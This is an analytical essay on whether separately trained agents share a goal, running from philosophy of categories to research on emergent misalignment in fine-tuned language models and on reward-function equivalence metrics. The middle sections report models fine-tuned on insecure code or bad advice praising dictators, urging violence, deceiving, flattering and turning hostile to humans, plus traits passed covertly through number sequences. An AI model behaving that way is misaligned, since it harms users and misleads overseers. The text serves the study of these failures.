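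We therefore have to decide which properties matter, and Goodman thought the answer depended too much on context to support any fixed classification. At an airport, a pilot compares bags by weight, while a passenger compares them by destination. Prediction has the same problem, because whatever the next robot does will resemble what earlier robots did in some way. Saying "the next run will be like the last" predicts nothing until someone specifies how the two will be alike.

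The objection also applies to actual games. Poker and share dealing both use real money, but share dealing isn't a game. Bambrough answered that the one thing games have in common is that they are games. Hommen defends this by arguing that some likenesses are basic, such as the one between two shades of blue, and that we learn to recognise them without being able to break them down into shared features. Even if this is right about games, it won't help two researchers who disagree about whether robot 4 seeks the dock.

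Bambrough's example of an arbitrary word is more useful. He imagined giving the name "alpha" to the star Sirius, his fountain pen, the Parthenon, the colour red, the number five and the letter Z. Nobody could learn from these examples what else to call an alpha. We could check whether labels for trained agents are arbitrary by showing people some labelled agents and asking them to label new ones. If people agree with one another, and their labels predict how the new agents do on further tests, the labels aren't arbitrary.

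### Central cases

Psychologists have measured how much the members of ordinary categories have in common. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, chose six categories, including furniture, vehicles and fruit, with 20 members each. They asked 400 students to list the attributes of some of these items. In four categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 members, and in the other two none did.

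Rosch and Mervis scored each attribute by the number of category members that had it, then scored each member by adding up the scores of its attributes. People tended to rate members with higher totals as better examples of the category, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. For example, a chair is a central case of furniture, and a telephone is a marginal one.

By this measure, Bambrough's five objects have no central case. Each has four features, and each feature belongs to four objects, so every object scores 16. Rosch and Mervis describe a looser pattern, a chain of items with the features AB, BC, CD and DE. The middle two score 4 and the two at the ends score 3. If the items were agents and the features were tests they passed, the two at the ends would belong to the same family without having passed any of the same tests. Belonging to a family therefore doesn't guarantee that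 two runs behave alike.

The study also suggests why people expect to find a common feature. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, but the five least typical had only two. Someone who hears "vehicle" and thinks of cars and buses will feel sure that all vehicles have a lot in common. Researchers who think of their best-behaved agents could similarly overestimate how much all their agents have in common.

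Rosch and Mervis found that narrower categories depended less on family resemblance, with many more attributes common to all chairs than to all furniture. Likewise, instances of a narrow goal such as "reaches docks" may have more in common than instances of a broader one such as "seeks useful objects".

### What holds a cluster together

Richard Boyd, a philosopher of science, added an explanation of why the features in a cluster occur together. The members of a biological species tend to share many features, though perhaps none that is essential, and processes such as interbreeding and common descent keep those features together. Boyd called such a kind a homeostatic property cluster. Unlike a list of resemblances, these processes give us a reason to expect an animal with some of the features to have the others.

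Something inside each robot could keep its tendencies together, such as a stored map that helps it in all five tests. But if every run had the same internal mechanism, that mechanism would be the common feature that the family view was supposed to do without. The training procedure could also keep the tendencies together, but the same procedure can produce lamp-seekers, just as one species can have males and females that look very different. A shared origin would then explain both sorts of robot without making them the same kind.

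Developers can check for a cluster if they also test robots they don't already call dock-seekers. In the table, 80 per cent of robots pass test B, but only 75 per cent of those that pass A also pass B, so passing one test seems to make passing another less likely. This is because the table includes only robots that fail exactly one test. If we add five lamp-seekers that fail every test, the overall pass rate for B drops to 40 per cent, but it is still 75 per cent among the robots that pass A. Robots that pass one test are now more likely to pass another, as they should be if there is a cluster.

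### Thin ice

Gilbert Ryle had already treated mental states as dispositions that show up in many ways. Someone who believes the ice is thin will skate warily, warn other skaters and imagine accidents. Schwitzgebel, in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, develops Ryle's approach by adding dispositions to think and feel in certain ways. The list of dispositions is open-ended, and a believer needs enough of them but not all. Similarly, someone can dislike the occasional party and still be an extravert.

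Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, extends this account to all attitudes, including desiring and intending. Having an attitude mainly means matching, closely enough and in the right respects, the profile of dispositions that ordinary people regard as characteristic of it. What a robot would do in a dark room doesn't depend on any observer, but whether this counts towards its wanting the dock depends partly on what people regard as characteristic of wanting.

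Some people match a profile only in part. Suppose a man sincerely says that women are as intelligent as men, but is always surprised when a woman says something clever. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* recommends describing such a person's dispositions in more detail rather than saying that he has or lacks the belief. Similarly, if a maze agent preferred a yellow gem to a red line but a green line to the gem, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether it prefers yellow, and we could describe its dispositions instead.

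Critics who think beliefs are stored representations would say that the man has two contradictory beliefs, which guide him on different occasions. They also object that a profile describes a pattern without explaining it. A mechanism like Boyd's could explain it, but if that mechanism turned out to be a stored representation, the critics would have been right about what produces the pattern.

In *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024), Schwitzgebel treats wanting, like believing, as being disposed to act and react in a characteristic pattern. He rejects the view that a desire is a certain feeling, a stored representation or a neural structure for reward. For humans, the pattern includes disappointment and relief as well as action. A robot may match only the actions, and it is unclear whether that is close enough to count as wanting.

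The threshold for counting as "close enough" also matters. If two robots each pass at least k of n tests, they have at least 2k − n passed tests in common. If the threshold is four out of five, they share at least three, but if it is six out of ten, they may share only two, and we would have little reason to expect them to act alike.

### The cat at the mousehole

In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) compares attempts to define goals with attempts to define dispositions. Some mid-twentieth-century philosophers defined goal-directed behaviour, such as a falcon hunting in a field, as behaviour that is both plastic and persistent. Plastic behaviour reaches a result from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent behaviour compensates for disturbances along the way.

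This leaves out goals that a system never reaches. Israel Scheffler's example was a cat that crouches at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. It seems to be after a mouse, but its behaviour would fit a bird just as well. We might say that its goal is a mouse because it would catch one if one appeared. But Tugby argues that this kind of definition fails in the same ways as the simple analysis of dispositions:

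- The goal may disappear when the test begins. If the cat's owner would put down some salmon just as the mouse appeared, the cat would ignore the mouse, although it was waiting for one until then.
- Something outside the system may block success. A bird of prey may keep missing because shadows disorient it.
- The system may produce a result that was not its goal. The cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, but it isn't crouching there for cream.

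Adding "unless something prevents it" makes the definition trivial. Tugby doesn't claim to have ruled out every such definition, but suggests that goal-directedness may instead be a real property of a system, a power to reach a result plastically and persistently. If so, what the cat would do with a mouse follows from its goal rather than constituting it.

On this account, the table of robots could be misleading. All five might have the same power, blocked by a different obstacle in each. If robot 5 fails test A only because its wheel jams, for example, it should pass once the developers fix the wheel, without any more training. If similar repairs let every robot pass every test, the robots would have shared a common disposition all along, even though their original test results showed only a family resemblance.

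Tugby's proposal doesn't require sharp boundaries, though. He notes that dispositions come in degrees, so goal-directedness probably does too, and that if the threshold is low, almost any power could count as goal-directed. On one of the more promising analyses he cites, a thing is disposed to do M in condition C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of C-cases. Researchers measured the maze agents' preferences in a similar way, as a share of levels. The analysis leaves open which levels to include and how large a share is suitable.

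### How the family view could be wrong

If the developers trained a thousand more robots, the family view would predict borderline cases. Some robots would pass two or three tests, and there might be no fact about whether they seek the dock. The number of different goals among the thousand would also depend on where the developers set the threshold.

Predictions about two robots should weaken as tests become less like those both robots pass. Robots 1 and 2 both cope with dark docks and blocked routes, so they will probably both reach a dark dock behind a barrier. Those shared successes are poor evidence of how they will handle repainted docks, on which they differ, and almost no evidence of what they will do in a room with two docks.

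These results wouldn't be decisive, because a single shared feature could also produce them if it were stronger in some runs than in others, or combined with different eyesight and motors. Editing the robots would be a better test, and researchers have tried something similar on misaligned language models. If one internal feature produces all five tendencies in every run, deleting it should remove all five, and adding it to a lamp-seeker should produce all five. If the tendencies only form a cluster, we should be able to remove the tendency to go round barriers and leave most of the others.

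Finding such a feature in every dock-seeking run would refute the family view of that goal, though not of every goal. Showing that robots fail all five tests when the feature is deleted wouldn't be enough, because a robot that can no longer see docks would fail them too. The family view would also fail if the developers couldn't use a pass on one test to help predict results on the others, even with the lamp-seekers included, because the label "seeks the dock" would then be no more useful than "alpha".

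## Misaligned fine-tuned models: a shared cause or a bundle of behaviours

Researchers have tried deleting a suspected common feature from language models with emergent misalignment, to see whether a whole range of bad behaviour disappears too. Betley, Tan and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) discovered this kind of misalignment when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes praised dictators, suggested violence as a way to make quick money or called for the end of humanity. The misalignment largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

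Other researchers have since produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips about extreme sports. Models trained on these different datasets came to behave badly in similar ways, which is more surprising than two seeds of one training program learning similar things from the same data. The models may all have acquired one property, or "misaligned" may be a label for several behaviours that often occur together.

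Researchers disagree about whether these models have a goal. On one account, fine-tuning changes what sort of author the model imitates, so the model takes on a character rather than an aim. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, suggest that the model may also have forgotten part of its earlier safety training. In the usual test, researchers ask the model a few separate questions and another language model grades the answers. This can't settle the disagreement, because it doesn't show whether the model would try a second route to a result if the first one failed. Fine-tuned GPT-4o also gave misaligned answers only 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, and 6 per cent of the time on a wider set of 48. It is safer to speak of a disposition to misbehave than of a goal, and to leave open whether there is one disposition or several.

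### A direction that several models share

At each layer, a language model's activations form a long list of numbers, which we can treat as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find a "misalignment direction", researchers average the activations over misaligned answers and subtract the average over aligned ones. If v is this direction, scaled to length 1, and h is any set of activations, they can remove the part of h that points along v and leave the rest alone:

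h′ = h − (h · v)v

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues took such a direction from one misaligned version of the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Removing it also suppressed misaligned behaviour in other versions fine-tuned on different data. If each dataset had produced its own kind of misalignment, removing a direction taken from one version shouldn't have suppressed misalignment in the others.

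Different mechanisms could still push activations in the same direction. To find out whether they do, researchers have to trace the direction back to the components that contribute to it.

### Three attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on extreme-sports recommendations. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original, and measured how far this moved the original's activations towards the fine-tuned model's misalignment direction. Out of 368 heads, the same three were among the five with the largest effect in every version.

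If the top fives were independent random draws, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would be less than one in a thousand. But the three versions inherited their heads from one model, in which some heads may be better placed to affect the layer Haseeb and Tahir measured. The full rankings agreed only moderately, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.60.

Haseeb and Tahir then restored each fine-tuned model's top five heads to their original outputs while the model answered questions. For comparison, they did the same with random sets of five heads from the same layers. The table gives the share of answers that an automated judge rated as misaligned.

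| Training data | No heads restored | Top five restored | Random five restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These heads contribute to the bad behaviour, unlike some of the heads in the bracket models, which predicted a rule without helping to produce it. The figures are rough because they come from only nine test prompts with 16 answers each, so a single prompt can move a rate by up to 11 percentage points. The medical model also kept more than half of its misaligned answers. Two of the five restored heads in each model weren't among the three that all the models shared, so the drop can't be attributed to the shared heads alone.

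A further experiment used only the three shared heads. Haseeb and Tahir transplanted their outputs from one fine-tuned model into another and checked how this affected the second model's preference between two fixed answers to the same question. Let S be the average log-probability per token of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. The fraction of the heads' effect that a transplant recovers is then:

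R = (S_transplant − S_restored) / (S_normal − S_restored)

S_normal is the preference of the unmodified fine-tuned model, S_restored is its preference with the three heads returned to their original outputs, and S_transplant is its preference with another model's heads. In the financial model, S_normal averaged 0.013, S_restored averaged −0.107, and S_transplant averaged −0.037 with the medical model's heads. The transplant recovered 0.070 of the 0.120 difference between S_normal and S_restored, or about 58 per cent.

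The six possible transplants recovered between 0.59 and 1.19 of the effect when averaged over questions, but the figure ranged from 0.02 to 2.73 on single questions. The heads are therefore partly interchangeable, at least in how they affect the probability of answers the medical model had already written. Haseeb and Tahir didn't test whether transplanted heads would make a model write misaligned answers of its own.

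This is some of the best evidence that separately fine-tuned models can share a mechanism as well as a pattern of behaviour. But a head's output depends on earlier layers, so the change each model learned may lie there and only pass through these heads. The three runs also used the same seed, so it is unclear whether a second medical model trained with a different seed would rely on the same heads as the first.

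### Eight kinds of misbehaviour

The judge in these experiments gives one verdict on each answer, so two models could get the same score but misbehave in different ways. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, looked for such differences by fine-tuning eight models on thirteen datasets each. They tested the 104 resulting models for abuse, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, made-up facts and sycophancy. They left out questions from the same subject area as the training data, since we would expect a model trained to give bad medical advice to give more of it.

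Some behaviours were common before fine-tuning, so Domingues and colleagues measured each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, the shift is:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 60 to 80 per cent, for example, gives a shift of 0.5, because 20 points is half of the 40-point gap between 60 and 100 per cent.

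The patterns varied a good deal with the model and the training data. In Gemma-4-31B, deception shifted by an average of 0.43, and no other behaviour shifted by more than 0.07. In Ministral-3-14B, seven of the eight behaviours shifted by more than 0.4. This model also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most studies use, but they did become more discriminatory.

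Domingues and colleagues also compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical scores on those eight questions. In 68 per cent of the pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. An earlier study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), similarly found that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tended to make directly harmful recommendations.

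These differences don't rule out a common cause. The single score accounts for about 60 per cent of the variation in the patterns, a large share for one number. The patterns also became more alike as misalignment increased, and were very similar in five models that scored between 0.45 and 0.48. There may be a common cause that dominates when it is strong, although Domingues and colleagues point out that very misaligned models also have less room to differ.

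If the models differed only in how strongly they had one property, all eight behaviours should rise and fall together. Hostility to humans, abuse and made-up facts mostly do, and the single score explains over 75 per cent of the variation in each. But it explains only 28 per cent of the variation in deception. This looks like a property cluster in Boyd's sense, with deception less correlated with the other behaviours. However, deception was already common before fine-tuning, with rates between 46 and 70 per cent, so small changes in the tendency to deceive produce large shifts in the rate.

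Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset with a single seed. Their error margins account for the choice of test questions but not for differences between runs, so some of the variety they found could come from chance. This concern is serious because *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that emergent misalignment often fails to recur when only the seed changes. If the seed can affect whether a model becomes misaligned, it might also affect whether a misaligned model is deceptive or abusive. We can't tell from 104 single runs how often that happens.

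### Misaligned, realigned and misaligned again

If all misaligned models share a property, we might expect it to last, or at least to leave a reliable trace. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. As few as 40 safe examples sharply reduced the rate of misaligned answers, and the second round of risky advice did not raise it again, so the model seemed to have become immune.

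The explanation was a difference in answer length. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched their lengths, the realigned model could become misaligned again. They also looked for a sudden turn in the path of the newly trained weights, an internal sign that earlier researchers had reported. It appeared early in the first phase but not in the later ones, so it didn't consistently accompany changes in behaviour.

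Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than its discoverers claimed. They reproduced the misalignment itself, so their experiments count more against the rapid recovery. Brittleness also doesn't favour several causes over one, because a single cause that acted like a switch would be easy to turn on and off. The missing turn in the weights is more relevant because it suggests that this turn isn't what misaligned models have in common, although Rao and colleagues had no random baseline to compare it with.

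### One base model

In each study, the models that share a direction or heads were fine-tuned from the same model. Soligo and colleagues compared versions of one 14-billion-parameter model, and Haseeb and Tahir compared versions of one 3-billion-parameter model. "Head 1 in layer 21" refers to corresponding components in Haseeb and Tahir's three models only because all three inherited it. In a model pretrained from another seed, the head with that number might do something quite different.

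*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives a reason to think that this ancestry matters. Nadaf had an unmodified copy of the 14-billion-parameter model process the same response twice, after an introduction that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. Since the words of the response were identical, any difference in the activations came from the description. Nadaf repeated this in four subject areas and kept the four directions that best captured the differences in each. The sets of directions from different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where 1 means that two sets span the same space. Random sets would overlap by about 0.0008.

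The model therefore had a general way of distinguishing reckless speakers from cautious ones before anyone trained it on bad advice. When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, 0 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 27.5 per cent when Nadaf removed random directions instead. Adding the directions to the unmodified model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

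This comes close to the experiment that could refute the family view. But the deletion also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data, so it may have removed the ability to play any bad character. Deleting the directions after fine-tuning removed only about a third of the misalignment, so a trained model may have other ways of expressing misalignment. Nadaf also used a single score for misalignment, so the experiment doesn't show whether the added directions produce deception, abuse and discrimination alike.

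Nadaf also compared three versions of the model fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Fine-tuning shifted the activations of all three in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random modifications. Nadaf takes this as evidence that the three versions share one structure, which seems reasonable for this model. But they may have inherited that structure from the original model, just as humans and macaques may have inherited their similar visual areas from a common ancestor. If so, the similarity between the three versions is weaker evidence of what bad advice does to language models in general.

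In GPT-4o, an unrelated model, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identified a "toxic persona" feature that could increase or reduce misaligned behaviour. This feature seems to play much the same role as Nadaf's directions, but the two models have different internal coordinates, so researchers can't simply check whether the directions match. So far, this is better evidence that the two models have something playing the same role than that they share the same internal mechanism.

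The base model doesn't determine everything, either. Zhang and colleagues compared how harmless a model's answers to each question were before its safety training and after fine-tuning on bad data. The average correlation was about 0.3, so the earlier scores explain only about 9 per cent of the variation in the later ones. Activations recorded before the fine-tuning predicted more of it, between 20 and 50 per cent. The later scores also differ between bad datasets, whereas Zhang and colleagues point out that they would be nearly identical on every question if the starting model alone determined them.

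### Traits hidden in numbers

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) suggests that a model's trait can leave traces in its output that only a closely related model picks up. The researchers gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on these sequences, which contained no mention of owls. The student became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. Misalignment spread in the same way, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with sinister associations. But the transfer generally failed unless the teacher and student started from the same model or closely matching ones.

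A simplified version of their mathematical argument shows why the starting point matters. Suppose both models start with weights θ₀, and the teacher acquires its trait through one small training step, Δ_T. For an input x, let J be the matrix that shows how the model's outputs change with small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by:

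Δ_S = a · E[JᵀJ] Δ_T

where a is a small positive number and E is the average over inputs. The student's step and the teacher's step are then related by:

Δ_S · Δ_T = a · E[‖JΔ_T‖²] ≥ 0

The right-hand side is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. This means the student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the inputs are about, and usually points partly towards it. The guarantee doesn't hold for a student with different initial weights, because its J is different and its outputs differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to the trait.

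The failed transfers show that the traces a trait leaves in unrelated data are specific to a set of weights. They don't establish that a fondness for owls is a different thing inside each base model. Two people might have the same favourite bird and still have handwriting habits that only a close relative would recognise. But the result is a reason not to treat transfer between copies of one model as evidence that the trait takes the same form in all models.

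Models can also pick up preferences by learning from the answers of an unrelated model. In one experiment in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Llama models trained to favour one group's political, educational or religious outlook answered ordinary questions, including maths problems. Smaller student models then learned from these teachers' answers. On average, students of opposing teachers came to differ in the same direction as their teachers did, even when the students were Qwen or OLMo models.

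The effect was small. Opposing teachers differed by an average of 63 percentage points in how often they sided with one group, while their students differed by 4 points for Llama, 1.5 for Qwen and 6 for OLMo. The OLMo students picked up more than the Llama students did, so the cause probably isn't the mechanism that Cloud and colleagues described, which should work best between closely related models. The teachers' answers may have carried more information than random-looking numbers do. In one set of two-option questions, for example, some opposing teachers differed by as much as 65 percentage points in how often they picked the first option.

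### Values and refusals from seed to seed

The value-preferences study also shows that a deliberately trained disposition changes little when only the seed changes. Even in the least stable combination of model and training method, political leanings typically varied by only about 8 percentage points between seeds. The main finding, that models become more one-sided than their training data, held for every seed.

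The political models were more consistent than the emergently misaligned ones, but the comparison isn't fair. The political models were answering questions that training had already covered in other words. Emergent misalignment concerns questions unlike anything in the training data, and in such situations the maze agents behaved differently from one another, as did the bracket models.

Models can also agree with Democratic positions equally often but differ in how easily their answers change. Some models in the study favoured Democratic positions from the first stage of training, while others favoured Republican positions at first and came to favour Democratic ones in a second stage. When the researchers scaled back the weight changes from the second stage, the first group switched 1 per cent of its Democratic answers and the second group switched 59 per cent. A plain instruction to choose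 the other party's answer changed 14 per cent of answers in the first group and 2 per cent in the second. Whether these models share a value therefore depends on whether the value includes how they respond to pressure, and on which kinds of pressure count.

A model's statements about its values can be a poor guide to its choices. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents describing a charter for assigning crews to trading voyages fairly, without regard to cost. This extra training, called midtraining, came between pretraining and fine-tuning. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the charter and the cheapest option later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

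Baines and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with 2 per cent of the examples changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter. The resulting model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. But in conversation the two models showed equal knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about equally often, so an interviewer would have concluded that they had the same values.

The drop also occurred in two smaller models, from 75 to 5 per cent and from 65 to 9 per cent, so it isn't limited to one base model. As in CoinRun, a few revealing examples had a large effect on what the system appeared to pursue. But Baines and colleagues trained most of their models only once, so these percentages don't show how much the results would differ in another run.

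The pretraining seed may matter more than later seeds. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 150 models and found that refusal patterns correlated at 0.984 between copies of one pretraining run but at only 0.811 between separate runs on the same data.

A similar comparison could help explain why misaligned models resemble one another. Researchers could pretrain a model several times from different seeds, fine-tune each version on the same bad advice with several more seeds, and score the eight behaviours separately. If the patterns of misbehaviour matched only among models from the same pretraining run, the resemblance would be mostly inherited from that run. If they also matched across pretraining runs, something about the data or the network's design would be producing the same disposition each time. Researchers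 would then have good reason to look in each version for a mechanism that plays the same role, even if it sits in different attention heads.

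## Reward functions: a mathematical test of sameness

Researchers have compared misaligned models by their answers, attention heads and activations, and each time had to decide what counted as a match. The mathematics of reinforcement learning offers a more exact test. If we can write two goals as reward functions, we can define what makes them the same and prove when they are.

A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to every step in which an agent in state s takes action a and arrives in state s′. Later rewards count for less. With a discount γ of 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its value for each step the agent has to wait. The score of a policy π is the total discounted reward it can expect:

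J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define two relations that can hold between reward functions in a given environment:

- same optimal policies: the policies with the highest score under one also have the highest score under the other;
- same ordering: for any two policies, both reward functions agree on which scores higher, or that they tie.

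Reward functions with the same ordering have the same optimal policies, but the converse isn't true. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three places. A user likes the first best and the third least, but the agent has learned to like the second least. The agent goes to the first place unless something blocks the way, in which case it goes to the third, which the user likes least. If sharing a goal includes agreeing about second-best options, having the same optimal policies isn't enough.

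### Three changes that make no difference

Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies the same way in an environment if and only if three kinds of change, alone or combined, can turn one function into the other.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number, like converting dollars to cents.

S′-redistribution changes the rewards for an action's outcomes without changing the action's average reward. If opening a door leads to one of two rooms with equal probability, a reward of 10 in one room and 0 in the other has the same average as a reward of 5 in both. Rewards for impossible outcomes can change by any amount, because they don't affect the average.

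Potential shaping gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds a term to each reward:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

At each step, the agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Along a path, the gain from entering a state cancels the loss from leaving it, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first term approaches zero as T grows, and the second depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's score changes by the same amount. Designers use shaping to give an agent earlier feedback without changing which policies are best.

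The changes that preserve only the optimal policies are much less restricted. One can choose a new value for every state and set the rewards so that the optimal actions achieve exactly that value and all others achieve less. The other actions can fall short by any amount, so the worse policies can end up in almost any order.

### A corridor with three squares

Suppose an agent in a corridor of three squares, A, B and C, can move one square left or right or stay where it is. The reward function R assigns 1 to entering C, which ends the episode, and 0 to any other step. B has a potential of 1, A and C have potentials of 0, and R′ is the shaped version of R with a discount of 0.9. For the step from A to B, R′ is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The last column shows a third reward function, which assigns 1 to each step to the right and −1 to each step to the left.

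| Step | R | R′ | Moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| B to C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B to A | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at B | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |

R′ looks like the goal of reaching B, since entering B is the only step it pays for. But any policy that starts at A earns the same total under R′ as under R:

| Plan, starting at A | R | R′ | Moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
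| Go straight to C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Go to B, back to A, then to C | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.64 |
| Go to B and stay there | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent starts at B, every plan earns 1 less under R′ than under R, so the plans still rank in the same order. By this test R and R′ are the same goal, although someone reading the two functions would probably describe them as different goals.

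The penalty for leaving B is necessary. If R′ gave 0 for going from B back to A, an agent could move back and forth between them forever, collecting about 4.74 in total, and never enter C. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) analyse this kind of mistake in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. In their example, an agent must pass through an unpleasant intermediate state to reach a very valuable one, then spend a long time in a neutral state before it can try again. If the designers add a reward for being in the intermediate state, even one that is a twentieth of the valuable state's reward, the agent does best by staying there, which is the worst possible outcome under the original reward. They also show that a common way of learning rewards from human choices can lead to this mistake, because people often choose things for what they lead to.

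The reward for moving right has the same optimal policy as R in this corridor, but it orders policies differently. Going to B and staying there scores higher than staying at A under the reward for moving right, but the two score the same under R. Whether the two rewards share an optimal policy also depends on where the prize is. Suppose the prize is at A, the agent starts at B, and R gives reward for entering whichever square holds the prize. The optimal policy is then to go left under both R and its shaped version, but to go to C under the reward for moving right. The CoinRun agents faced a similar choice when researchers moved the coin.

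### Same here, different elsewhere

Gleave and colleagues note that potential shaping and scaling preserve the optimal policies however the environment responds to actions, provided that the states, actions and discount stay the same. S′-redistribution can change the optimal policies when the environment's responses change. A version of R that also subtracted 1,000 for jumping from A to C would rank policies exactly as R does while such jumps are impossible. If someone then built a passage from A to C, using it would give a higher return under R, but walking would under the other version.

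Changing the discount can have a similar effect. Suppose B's potential were 10 instead of 1, and the designers still computed the shaped rewards with a discount of 0.9. An agent with that discount would go to C. But an agent with a discount of 0.5 would go to B and stay there, because losing 1 per step forever would reduce its discounted return less than losing 9 at once.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the agent's actions ever make a difference, two reward functions that are equivalent under one discount can be as different as possible under another, even if the two discounts are almost equal. The same is true of any change in how the environment responds to actions. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) finds that comparisons between policies generally don't carry over to a new environment or discount without further assumptions.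 Two agents could therefore have the same goal relative to their training rooms and different goals relative to a new room. The stricter relation, which allows only shaping and scaling, is the better test for claims about behaviour out of distribution.

### Measuring how far apart two goals are

So far we have only asked whether two goals match, but we may also want to say that they are nearly the same. Comparing the rewards number by number is a poor way to do this, because doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the preferences. Also, two reward functions with tiny values of opposite sign are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders.

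Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It starts by removing any potential shaping, replacing each reward with a standardised value:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here A is a random action, and S and S′ are random states. In the corridor, the step from A to B earned 0 under R and 0.9 under R′, but its standardised value is about −0.23 under both (if every square is equally likely to be drawn, and R would also pay 1 for an impossible jump from A to C). EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two sets of standardised rewards over a sample of steps, and turns it into a distance:

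D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for opposite ones and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones. Gleave and colleagues prove that it sets an upper limit on regret, which is how much reward an agent loses under one goal by pursuing another. The limit holds even in unfamiliar environments, if the sample covers the steps the agents take there.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, found two main faults in EPIC. First, its limit on regret depends on the size of the numbers in the reward function, when what matters is the gap between the best and worst scores a policy can get. If the numbers are huge and the gap is tiny, an agent could lose nearly everything it might have earned without exceeding the limit. Second, a positive EPIC distance doesn't show that two goals differ, because some reward functions a positive distance apart order policies identically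 however the environment works.

Their own distances, called STARC metrics, remove S′-redistribution as well as potential shaping. If c(R) is the standardised reward function and ‖c(R)‖ is its size, one such metric is:

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖ c(R₁)/‖c(R₁)‖ − c(R₂)/‖c(R₂)‖ ‖

Dividing by the size removes positive scaling. The STARC distance is then 0 exactly when the two reward functions rank policies the same way. We can picture each policy as a point that records how often it takes each step, and each reward function as a direction. Policies further along in that direction score higher. STARC in effect measures the angle between the two reward functions' directions. Skalse and colleagues prove that a small distance guarantees low regret, and that a large distance guarantees that some change of policy would cause high regret. Any other distance with both guarantees agrees with STARC up to constant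 factors.

They also compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable STARC metric. In a larger simulation of a robot arm, they had to estimate the distance by sampling. On a scale from 0 to 2, the estimate was 1.71 for a reward function and its opposite, and 0.90 for a reward function and a shaped copy of it, although the true distance between those two is 0. Estimates like these can rank pairs by similarity, but they can't confirm that two goals are the same.

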